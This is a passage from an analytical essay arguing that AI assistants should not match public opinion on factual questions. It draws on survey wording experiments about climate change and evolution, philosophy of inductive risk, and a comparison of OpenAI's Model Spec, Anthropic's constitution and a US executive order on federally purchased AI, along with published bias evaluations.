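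The AP-NORC/EPIC survey included a middle option, that humans and nature contribute about equally. According to NCSE's *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population*, the survey asked about causes only if people first said that climate change is happening, which 74 percent did. Of these, 54 percent chose mostly or entirely human causes, which is 40 percent of all respondents.

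| Survey in 2026 (percent of all respondents) | Mostly or entirely human causes | Natural or equal causes, or no warming | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March | 48 | 34 | 17 |
| Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, April | 59 | 34 | 6 |
| Gallup, March | 64 | 34 | 3 |
| AP-NORC/EPIC | 40 | 44 | 16 |

In each of the first three surveys, 34 percent of people either blamed nature or denied the warming. The exact match is partly luck, since each survey has a margin of error, but it suggests that the wording mainly changed how many of the others gave the scientific answer. A model matched to any of these three surveys would tell about one user in three something false. A model matched to the fourth would do so in 44 percent of conversations, because the answer "about equally" also conflicts with the evidence that humans are the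 main cause.

Climate scientists agree far more. The Yale and George Mason report cites a review of six studies, which found that 90 to 100 percent of climate scientists were convinced that humans are causing global warming. Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* discusses a review by Cook and colleagues of about 12,000 research abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1 percent endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming.

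Public answers about evolution vary even more from survey to survey. Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 39 percent of Americans said God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years and 47 percent said humans evolved over millions of years, compared with 20 and 62 percent of Canadians. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* (2024) reports 37 percent for creation in the present form, 34 percent for evolution guided by God and 24 percent for evolution without God. But in Pew's 2023–24 study of religion, only 17 percent said humans have always existed in their present form, while 47 percent chose evolution guided or allowed by God or a higher power and 33 percent chose evolution in which God had no role, according to NCSE's *Vast majority of Americans accept human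 evolution, new survey finds*. Among the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science whom Pew surveyed in 2014, 98 percent said humans had evolved.

An earlier Pew Research Center experiment shows how much the question format affects answers about evolution. A random half of respondents first chose between evolution and humans always having existed in their present form, and only those who chose evolution were then asked about God's role. Of this half, 31 percent rejected evolution. The other half saw three options at once, including evolution guided by God, and only 18 percent rejected it. A model matched to the older, two-step format would deny evolution to nearly twice as many users as one matched to the three-option format.

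This can't be the only reason Gallup found so many more creationists than Pew, since Gallup also offered evolution guided by God as an answer. Gallup's creationist statement credits God with creating humans, while Pew's doesn't mention God, so some people may choose Gallup's statement to affirm their faith.

### Knowing the theory without affirming it

In 2012, the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, asked half of its respondents whether it was true or false that human beings "developed from earlier species of animals". The other half saw the same statement with "according to the theory of evolution" in front of it. NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that 48 percent answered "true" without the preface and 72 percent with it. For the statement that the universe began with a big explosion, adding "according to astronomers" raised the share from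 39 to 60 percent.

The first version was part of a test of scientific literacy, but the National Science Board stopped counting it in 2010 on the grounds that it may measure personal belief instead of knowledge, as NCSE reports. The experiment supports that decision, because it suggests that about a quarter of US adults know the evolutionary account of humans but don't say it is true. It doesn't show that they secretly believe the account, since someone can know it and sincerely reject it, just as an atheist can know the Genesis account of creation.

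In 2014, 2,000 US adults took an 18-item test of science knowledge, numeracy and reasoning. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, compared people who had the same score but differed in how religious they were. At an average score, a relatively non-religious person had an 80 percent chance of marking the evolution statement true, and a relatively religious person about 30 percent. For a religious person in the top 1 percent of scores, the chance was about 23 percent. Religious and non-religious people with the same score did equally well on the other questions he compared, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. When the evolution statement included the preface, the difference between the two groups disappeared.

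Politics had a similar effect on answers about climate change. Among people with average scores on the science test, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80 percent chance of saying that the Earth is warming mainly because of human activity, compared with under 20 percent for a conservative Republican. Among people who scored one standard deviation higher, the gap was wider, at 90 percent versus 13 percent. People's ratings of the danger of global warming had a correlation of 0.65 (in absolute value) with their political outlook. Party and ideology had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, so the climate question predicted people's politics about as well as a question about politics did.

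Kahan concludes that these questions measure who people are rather than what they know. He argues that one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it can hurt that person a lot. This gives people a reason to adopt their group's beliefs, and on his account they can do so sincerely.

Kahan built a test of climate science to measure knowledge separately. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, says that most of the test's items began with "Climate scientists believe that", to copy the effect of the evolution preface. The test also included false claims that would appeal to people worried about climate change, such as that global warming will increase the risk of skin cancer. Kahan reports that people with opposing politics disagree little about what scientists know about climate change.

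That conclusion may be too optimistic. In the 2026 Yale and George Mason survey, 25 percent of Americans thought scientists disagreed a lot about whether warming is happening. Kahan himself cites experiments in which people accepted or dismissed evidence about scientists' views depending on whether it suited their group. Asking people what scientists think probably reduces the pressure to show loyalty, but on climate change, loyalty also affects what people think scientists have found.

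### What happens when correct answers pay

Researchers can also test whether people mean what they say by paying them for correct answers. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with factual questions whose answers could make one party look better than the other. In the first, people who could win a gift card by answering correctly showed less than half the usual gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the second, small cash payments for correct answers cut the gap by about 60 percent. Paying for correct answers and a smaller amount for "don't know" cut it by about 80 percent.

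A simplified version of their reasoning explains why the second payment matters. Suppose a respondent gets satisfaction worth $c$ from giving the answer that flatters their party, and thinks this answer has a probability $p$ of being right. If a correct answer pays $m$, the respondent will still give the flattering one when

$$c + pm > (1-p)m$$

Let $c$, the value to a respondent of giving the answer that flatters their party, be 20 cents, and let $m$, the payment for a correct answer, be one dollar. For someone who thinks the flattering answer is only 20 percent likely to be right, giving it is worth 40 cents and giving the other answer is worth 80, so they switch. For someone who thinks it is 45 percent likely, the values are 65 and 55 cents, so they stick with it. Offering 70 cents for "don't know" changes the second person's answer but not the first's. Some of the gap that remains when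 only correct answers pay can therefore come from people guessing in their party's favour.

It's less clear whether paying people for correct answers would reveal what they believe about climate change. A sceptic who wants the dollar may give the answer he expects the researchers to mark as correct, without believing it. The evolution preface has the same problem.

There is also evidence that many false beliefs are sincere. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested whether people who endorse political rumours are only expressing dislike of the other side. He found little sign of this across several experiments that encouraged honest answers. Costello and colleagues' experiments also suggest sincerity, because factual evidence changed conspiracy believers' ratings, which would be unlikely if the ratings were only displays of loyalty.

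Insincere answers and guessing probably explain part of the partisan gap on some political facts, but we can't assume they explain most denial of climate change. In the 2026 Yale and George Mason survey, 16 percent of people said global warming isn't happening, and 10 percent said they were extremely or very sure of this.

### What a matched model would copy

The 22 percent of Americans who blame climate change on natural patterns probably include people who have thought about the question and reached the wrong conclusion, people who trust their party on it, people who are guessing, and a few who deliberately give an answer they don't believe. A model trained to match the 22 percent doesn't learn these reasons, because its target would be the same whether all of the respondents were sincere or none were.

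People's reasons for giving a wrong answer affect how well matching represents them. If they answer sincerely, a matched model represents their beliefs and repeats their mistake. If they answer to show loyalty, the model reports a belief that nobody holds. The user gets a false answer in both cases, but in the second the fairness argument for matching also fails, because the model doesn't represent any group's beliefs.

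Survey answers can also express loyalty to a group, but the same answers from a model do not. A person who tells a pollster that warming is natural may be showing loyalty to their community. A model belongs to no community, so a user who asks it why summers are getting hotter will read "natural patterns" as a claim about the climate.

A matched model trained on both versions of the 2012 question would affirm that humans developed from earlier animals in 48 percent of replies. Asked whether the theory of evolution includes this claim, it would say yes in 72 percent of replies and deny or fail to confirm it in the other 28 percent, even though the theory plainly does include it.

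A developer might try to respect users' identities by having the model match the views of each user's group. Based on Pew's 2026 figures, the model would then name human activity as the main cause of climate change in 75 percent of conversations with Democrats and 21 percent of those with Republicans. If Kahan is right that the problem comes from treating climate beliefs as signs of group membership, such a model would make it worse by repeating to each side what its members already say.

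Pew's three-option question suggests a better way to take identity into account. People were more willing to accept evolution when they could also say that God had guided it. A model can tell every user that humans evolved without ruling on whether God had a part in it. Fossils and DNA can show common descent, but they can't settle whether a higher power intended the result. Religious users then don't have to read the answer as an attack on their faith.

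### Simulated opinion on global warming

A simulator has to reproduce these answers, including the false ones. In *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (2024), Lee, Peng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Demographic details were enough to reproduce how people had voted for president, but not what they thought about global warming. When the researchers added psychological details related to global warming, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 53 to 91 percent, depending on the question. The models also underestimated Black Americans' concern about global warming.

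Those accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how accurate a program would be if it predicted the most common answer for everyone. The added details also make the task easier, since a person's involvement in the issue is a strong clue to their opinion.

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) warns that simulated publics can show recognisable political patterns without the diversity of real ones. On climate change, a simulator could get the gap between the parties right by having nearly every simulated Republican deny human causes, but it would then miss the differences among Republicans. In Pew's survey, about four in ten Republicans under 30 said human activity was the main cause, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 and over.

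The wording experiments would also make a good test. Researchers could give simulated respondents both versions of the evolution statement and see whether the share answering "true" rises from about 48 to about 72 percent. A model could produce the first figure because the published result was in its training data. Reproducing the change would be better evidence that it has learned how people respond to such questions, especially if the test used a new statement with no published results.

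### How much evidence is enough

The factual questions so far have had answers that don't depend on anyone's values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that accepting any scientific hypothesis involves a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

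A little decision theory makes this precise. Let $p$ be the probability that the hypothesis is true, $F$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)F < pR$, which means

$$p > \frac{F}{F+R}$$

If wrongly approving the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 99.9 percent. If the two possible mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

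People with the same evidence could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to accept a claim. Someone who worries more about the cost of climate policy than about floods might demand more evidence that humans are causing the warming. But this explains little of the disagreement in the surveys. Someone who demands more evidence has a reason to answer "not sure", or perhaps "no solid evidence", but no reason to accept that natural patterns are the main cause, because that claim has much less evidence behind it.

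Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. He gave the example of a vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor planning to give it to children should demand more certainty that it is safe than a vet planning to give it to monkeys, so no single threshold for accepting it as safe would suit both.

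This advice fits an assistant well, because the same model answers people with very different things at stake. It can state how likely each side effect of a medicine is, instead of telling everyone that the medicine is or isn't safe. Each user can then decide how much risk to accept. This approach depends on the model giving accurate probabilities, which it often doesn't when the evidence is thin.

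Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 percent has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 95 percent. Jeffrey held that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. That seems right, but some value judgments remain, because the probability depends on decisions that researchers made earlier.

Heather Douglas developed this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours lowers the chance of missing a real danger but raises the chance that a harmless dose looks dangerous. Any probability of cancer later calculated from these counts depends on that choice,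 and a reader who sees only the final figure can't undo it. The researchers could publish results for both ways of counting, but a large study involves too many such choices to report every combination.

Douglas also argues, in her later work, that values can help decide how much evidence to require but can't replace evidence. Disliking carbon taxes might be a reason to check climate research carefully, but it is no reason to think that carbon dioxide traps less heat.

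None of this supports matching public opinion. Even if survey respondents differed only in their thresholds, a random draw would give each user an answer based on a stranger's threshold, so a cautious parent could get an answer suited to someone more willing to take risks.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Values can also enter through the words of a question. Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), used "cruel" as an example. Calling a teacher cruel both describes his behaviour and criticises him. Defining "cruel" as "causing great suffering", with disapproval added, doesn't separate the two, because surgeons caused great suffering before anaesthetics and most of them weren't cruel. Putnam argued that we can't tell which acts the word applies to without sharing some of the outlook behind it.

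Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 68 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans think climate change is harming people in the US a great deal or quite a bit. Researchers can count deaths in heatwaves and damage from floods, and estimate how much of each is due to warming, but no measurement establishes how much harm counts as "a great deal." A model can give the estimates and let users make that judgment themselves.

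In the same survey, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change. That question depends heavily on values, and the gap between the parties was 56 points, compared with 46 points on harm and 54 points on the cause of the warming. A gate based on political division would therefore rate the question of cause about as value-laden as the question of policy.

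### Are genetically modified foods safe?

"Safe" is another word that describes and judges. It refers to the chance of harm, but also implies that this chance is low enough. The question of whether genetically modified (GM) foods are safe therefore combines several questions, and they call for different kinds of answer:

| Question | What would settle it | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
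| Do the GM foods on sale cause more illness than similar foods? | Health data, feeding studies and chemical analysis | Give every user the answer the evidence supports |
| Could a particular new GM food cause allergies? | Tests of that food | Ask which food, and give the results |
| How likely is a harm that nobody has detected yet? | Evidence that is still incomplete | Give a rough probability and the reasons for it |
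| How much risk is acceptable, and in return for what? | Nothing measurable | Work from the user's priorities, or set out the main positions |
| Should shops have to label GM foods? | Partly evidence on what labels do, partly views on the right to know | Answer the factual part, then set out the positions on the rest |

On the first question, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The second must be answered separately for each food. In the 1990s, for example, tests showed that a soybean with a gene from the Brazil nut could trigger nut allergies, and the developer abandoned it.

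Rewording the main question as a comparison makes it easier to answer. Judging whether a food is "as safe to eat as ordinary maize" requires only measuring the two foods against each other, not deciding how much risk is acceptable in general. Calling the food "safe" in this sense involves much less of a value judgment. A reply could open with the comparison and add that people disagree about how much weight to give unknown long-term effects.

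People can disagree in this way even when they agree completely on the facts. Suppose two shoppers both think it 99 percent likely that a new food has no hidden long-term harm. The first thinks eating a harmful food would be 19 times as bad as missing out on a harmless one, so she needs to be at least 95 percent sure the food is harmless, and she buys it. The second thinks it would be 999 times as bad, so he needs to be at least 99.9 percent sure, and he doesn't buy it. If the food became much cheaper than his other options, missing out on it would be worse for him, and he might buy it.

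Matching public opinion on the original question would combine all these judgments. In Pew's 2014 surveys, 88 percent of the scientists but only 37 percent of US adults said GM foods were generally safe to eat. Some of the remaining adults may have known the evidence and wanted more certainty, while others may have believed that GM foods had made people ill. A model matched to the public would give more than six in ten users the answer "unsafe" or "not sure", without showing whether that answer reflected caution or a false belief.

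### Telling factual statements from opinions

People often find it hard to separate fact from opinion. In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), Pew had 5,035 US adults sort five factual statements and five opinions. Only 26 percent sorted all five factual statements correctly, and 35 percent sorted all five opinions correctly. Guessing would get all five right about 3 percent of the time, so people did much better than chance, but most made at least one mistake on each set.

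Political loyalty also affected how people sorted the statements. For example, 89 percent of Democrats but only 63 percent of Republicans classified the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States as factual. People who called a factual statement an opinion also tended to disagree with it, so some of them may have used "opinion" to mean a claim they didn't believe.

All five of Pew's factual statements were true, so the test couldn't show whether people understand that a false statement can be factual too. The 2019 YouGov survey analysed in *Fact-opinion differentiation* included false ones and found similar partisan errors.

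Such errors also affect how users read a model's answers. Someone who thinks the cause of global warming is a matter of opinion may take "human activity is the main cause" as the model's political view, even if the developer has carefully kept values out of the answer. A reply is harder to read this way if it includes evidence the user can check, such as the fact that the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled. Greenhouse gases should produce this pattern, whereas a brighter sun should have warmed both.

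## Rules for deployed assistants

Some users mistake correct answers for political views, which gives AI companies and the governments that buy their products a reason to publish rules for how assistants answer. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and a US executive order of July 2025 covers the language models that federal agencies buy. All three require truthful answers to questions of fact and restrict models from taking sides on contested questions of value, though they separate the two kinds of question somewhat differently. None calls for a model to give each answer as often as the public gives it.

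### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) uses "Is the Earth flat?" as its example of a factual question. The assistant should answer with evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. On a matter of personal taste, such as a user's liking for anchovy ice cream, it can just chat.

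An assistant that followed these rules would tell every user that the Earth is round and give every user the same range of views on euthanasia. This is close to Overton pluralism on moral questions, with no pluralism on settled factual ones.

Public opinion still has a small role. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two criteria can conflict. For example, 38 percent of Carsey's respondents accepted the claim about hidden evidence of alien visitors. Judged by acceptance, the claim would take up more than a third of the reply, whereas judged by evidence it would get a sentence or two on why it fails. The rule for factual questions suggests that evidence should take priority, but the instruction about attention doesn't rank the two.

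The Model Spec also gives some moral questions a single answer. The assistant should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it should answer "Yes" when a user asks whether misgendering one person would be okay if it stopped a nuclear war. So the Model Spec separates settled questions from contested ones, and some of the settled ones are about values. A model matched to the opinions of the free population of the American South in 1850 would presumably have defended slavery in many of its replies. Fixing the answer in advance prevents this, but it means OpenAI decides which moral questions are settled.

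One of OpenAI's examples shows how a factual question can be treated as a matter of values. A user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The model reply states that higher taxes can raise money for public services, that some people think them fairer, and that opponents expect less investment and more money moving abroad. It ends by listing revenue goals, economic impact and values as considerations in the decision. This summarizes the debate fairly, but how much money moves abroad when taxes rise is a factual question, and economists have tried to measure it. The reply presents the claim as something one side believes and doesn't indicate how large the effect is. A user could conclude that the whole matter depends on values.

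### Asking for one side

Balance is the default, but users and developers can steer an assistant toward a particular viewpoint, which is called steerable pluralism. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the assistant should write one. A developer can also have it answer every question about affirmative action as an opponent would.

In one example, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate. In an acceptable reply, the assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". The user can see that this answer is random, but would not see the randomness in a distributionally pluralistic model's answer.

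OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can override it. Objectivity and the rule against lying are user-level defaults, which users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction. Guidelines are weaker, and context alone can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it, so that the change stays visible.

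A developer could apparently tell an OpenAI model to match public opinion, even on whether the Earth is flat. The developer would know about the instruction, but people using the developer's app might never know. OpenAI warns that some intentional deception breaks its usage policies. For its own products, including ChatGPT, it has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

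### When to sound unsure

A further section covers uncertainty. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. We can see what this implies by attaching some invented points, say 10, 8, 0, −8 and −16. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, hedging beats confidence when

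$$8p - 8(1-p) > 10p - 16(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is below 0.8. Hedging beats silence when $p$ is above 0.5. A model should therefore be confident above 80 percent, hedge between 50 and 80 percent, and otherwise admit that it doesn't know. Different points would move the thresholds, and OpenAI wants more caution where a mistake could do serious harm. But in every version, the decision depends on how likely the answer is to be true. The number of people who disagree with it doesn't matter, so a model has no reason to hedge about the shape of the Earth.

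By default, the assistant should also avoid percentages and use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", though users can still ask for a number. These phrases are easier to read but lack the precision that Wagner and Abend want from stated probabilities. However, models' stated probabilities are often inaccurate, and a precise but wrong number can mislead people more than a vague phrase.

### What has changed since October 2025

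The December 2025 revision mainly added rules for conversations with teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The August 2026 revision matters more for factual questions because it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a user who asks where the government keeps its alien bodies is assuming that it has them, so a helpful answer has to address that assumption first.

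The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising the company's guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

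OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that replies should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, but kept objectivity as one of the firmer defaults. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they would probably like to hear it.

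In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a new example in which a user who once described themselves as "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The good reply explains the decision and gives the views of its supporters and critics. The bad one opens by complaining that the conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs.

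This rules out a model that infers which party a user supports and then repeats that party's beliefs about climate change. Personal values can still shape advice. In another example, reported by Infobae, a model comparing job offers can consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets the user correct it.

Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. I think this also applies to the flat Earth example, which shows what OpenAI means by a factual question but gives little help with questions that combine facts and values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also accepts that its current models don't fully follow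 the text.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on descriptions of good character than on rules, but its conclusions are similar. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must all serve people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words rather than loaded ones, and not volunteer its opinions on divisive issues.

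Claude should be reticent mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Anthropic gives the roundness of the Earth as an example, and adds that being even-handed doesn't excuse "false balance".

Some factual questions are unsettled, and a simple division into facts and values would miss them. For example, studies of whether a minimum wage of a certain size reduces employment have reached different results, so Claude can present that question as open without treating it as a matter of taste.

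Anthropic says Claude should basically never lie, and it counts white lies and misleading selections of true facts as lies. Claude should also be open about how confident it is, and its confidence should match how likely a claim is to be true. Arguing a side or playing a role at a user's request doesn't count as lying, because neither is a sincere assertion. Claude can therefore simulate a saver who gets compound interest wrong if a user asks for one.

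The two companies differ on what a model should tell a user who asks for its own view. OpenAI lets its assistant answer a question about affirmative action by saying it has no opinions on the topic. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can politely decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. If a model's answers lean one way, Anthropic's approach seems more honest. But it's unclear whether a model has opinions at all, and a user told of a hidden opinion may start looking for signs of it in everything else the model writes.

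### The US order on AI bought by federal agencies

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets out two principles.

The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models to manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

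In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, said that agencies should obtain, at a minimum, a vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants to know more can ask how the vendor trained the model, what instructions the model runs under, and how it did on tests for bias. Vendors generally don't have to hand over the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

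These documents can show how a vendor tried to make a model truthful, but not whether a particular answer is true. Neither the order nor the guidance names a body to decide that. In practice, the agency that bought the model decides first. If the agency finds a breach of the terms and the vendor doesn't fix it within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The vendor could challenge this under ordinary government contract law, and a board or court might then have to rule on a question of science or history.

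A vendor that wants to keep its contract has an incentive to avoid that fight. If an agency's leaders are wrong about a medicine, the safest answer for the vendor may not be the most accurate one.

### One question under all three texts

Suppose a user asks: "Does racial bias affect hiring in the US, and should the law make employers do more about it?" The first question is largely factual. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than similar applicants with distinctively white names. The second question depends on how people weigh equal treatment against employers' freedom and the cost of new rules, and partly on whether such rules work.

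| Text | Does bias affect hiring? | Should the law require more? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Give the best-supported answer, using reliable sources | Set out the main positions without a stance |
| Claude's constitution | State plainly whatever the evidence clearly shows, and keep any real ambiguity | Give balanced information and don't volunteer an opinion |
| US order | Be truthful and objective, and acknowledge gaps in the evidence | Make no partisan judgment unless the user prompts it or can readily see it |

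In theory, one reply could satisfy all three. It would report the experiment, explain that it measured how companies treated applicants and not what recruiters were thinking, and then describe the arguments about the law.

The order requires both truth and neutrality but has no rule for a finding that sounds partisan, a difficulty that the companies' texts don't create. Its opening section describes DEI as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers can study whether recruiters have unconscious biases and whether discrimination is concentrated in particular companies. If an assistant reported the results, a vendor could argue that the reply was truth-seeking, while an official could argue that it promoted a dogma the order lists, especially if it repeated the word "systemic" from the paper's title.

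A distributionally pluralistic model would fail the factual half under any of the texts, because it would tell some users that hiring is free of bias, in proportion to the share of the public that believes it. On the second half, it would argue for new laws to some users and against them to others, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both want each user to see both sides. It is less clear whether the model would violate the order, because the developer would have built partisan verdicts into individual replies but might argue that its published documentation made this readily accessible.

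### How well models keep to the rules

The companies' own tests mostly check whether a model treats the two political sides alike. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for about 500 prompts, which covered 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and presenting political opinions as the model's own. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that under 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias.

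In OpenAI's tests, neutral prompts produced little political bias and emotionally charged ones a moderate amount, with strongly liberal prompts pulling the models furthest from objectivity. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that outsiders can't easily evaluate these findings without knowing how OpenAI wrote and sorted the prompts. It also questions the use of GPT-5 as a judge, since GPT-5 learned from opinionated text.

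Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing from opposite political sides. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful and detailed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. All of these models now have successors.

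Treating both sides alike is a good standard for questions of value but can be a bad one for questions of fact. Suppose one side is wrong about a settled fact in five of every hundred pairs, and a truthful model gives that side a weaker answer. The truthful model can then score at most 95 percent, and a model that scores 97 percent has given at least two false claims per hundred pairs the same support as the truth. This problem is smaller when the prompt openly asks for a persuasive essay, since arguing a side on request isn't dishonest. But the headline scores don't separate prompts that have a settled factual answer from the rest, so we can't tell whether a model lost points for bias or for accuracy.

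*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader OpenAI test that uses a set of scenarios to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. The Model Spec's defaults include factuality and honesty. OpenAI believes the results show real improvement over time, although a small part of the measured improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

Outside researchers have studied slant and accuracy separately. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. The raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and saw less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. These ratings measure perceived slant, which matters for trust, but a correct answer can also seem slanted to someone who disagrees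 with it.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One criterion was whether the assistant distinguished opinion from fact. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 percent. The test used free versions from 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows that a model can often misuse sources even when its company has a good rule about reliable ones.

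### Who decides which sources are reliable

Each of these rules depends on an authority that some people reject. OpenAI relies on reliable sources and scientific support, Anthropic on clear evidence and the judgment of informed people, and the order ultimately on a government agency. In a 2024 Pew survey, 76 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. In 2025, Gallup found that 28 percent had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media, and Pew found that 17 percent trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. Someone who trusts none of them could object that "factual accuracy" just means agreeing with institutions they never chose. Matching public opinion seems to avoid this objection, because everyone's belief counts equally.

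The authorities can also be wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognise that it could spread through the air, and the organisation later changed its position. An assistant that treated official bodies as the final word would have confidently repeated the mistake, while one that weighed the evidence itself might at least have reported that the matter was uncertain. Anthropic allows for this, saying that seeking the truth may require disagreeing with experts.

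But matching opinion also needs an authority, because somebody has to choose the population, pollster, wording and date. The surveys on the flat Earth and global warming show how much these choices can change the result. A person who distrusts scientists and the media may also distrust pollsters. Matching opinion would not have helped in March 2020 either, because most people had learned about the virus from the same officials and news reports.

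The two kinds of authority also differ in whether a user can challenge them. A user can read a study that an assistant cites, find a flaw and argue back. But when the assistant gives a false answer because 10 percent of people believe it, the user has no argument to rebut, since the popularity of a belief is not a reason to think it true.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A newspaper that picks bad sources misleads its own readers, who can compare it with another paper. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users can spread the same mistake to all of them at once, and so can a government that makes its view of the facts a condition of sale. Publishing the rules helps outsiders notice such mistakes but doesn't oblige anyone to correct them.

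OpenAI has also consulted the public about its rules through a process it calls collective alignment, which gathers people's views on how its models should behave. It made several changes to the Model Spec in September 2025 based partly on this process. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects such as mathematics, but can't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make. Sharing political opinions involves such a trade-off, so a survey of what people want is relevant to whether an assistant should do it, but not to what an assistant should say about the shape of the Earth.
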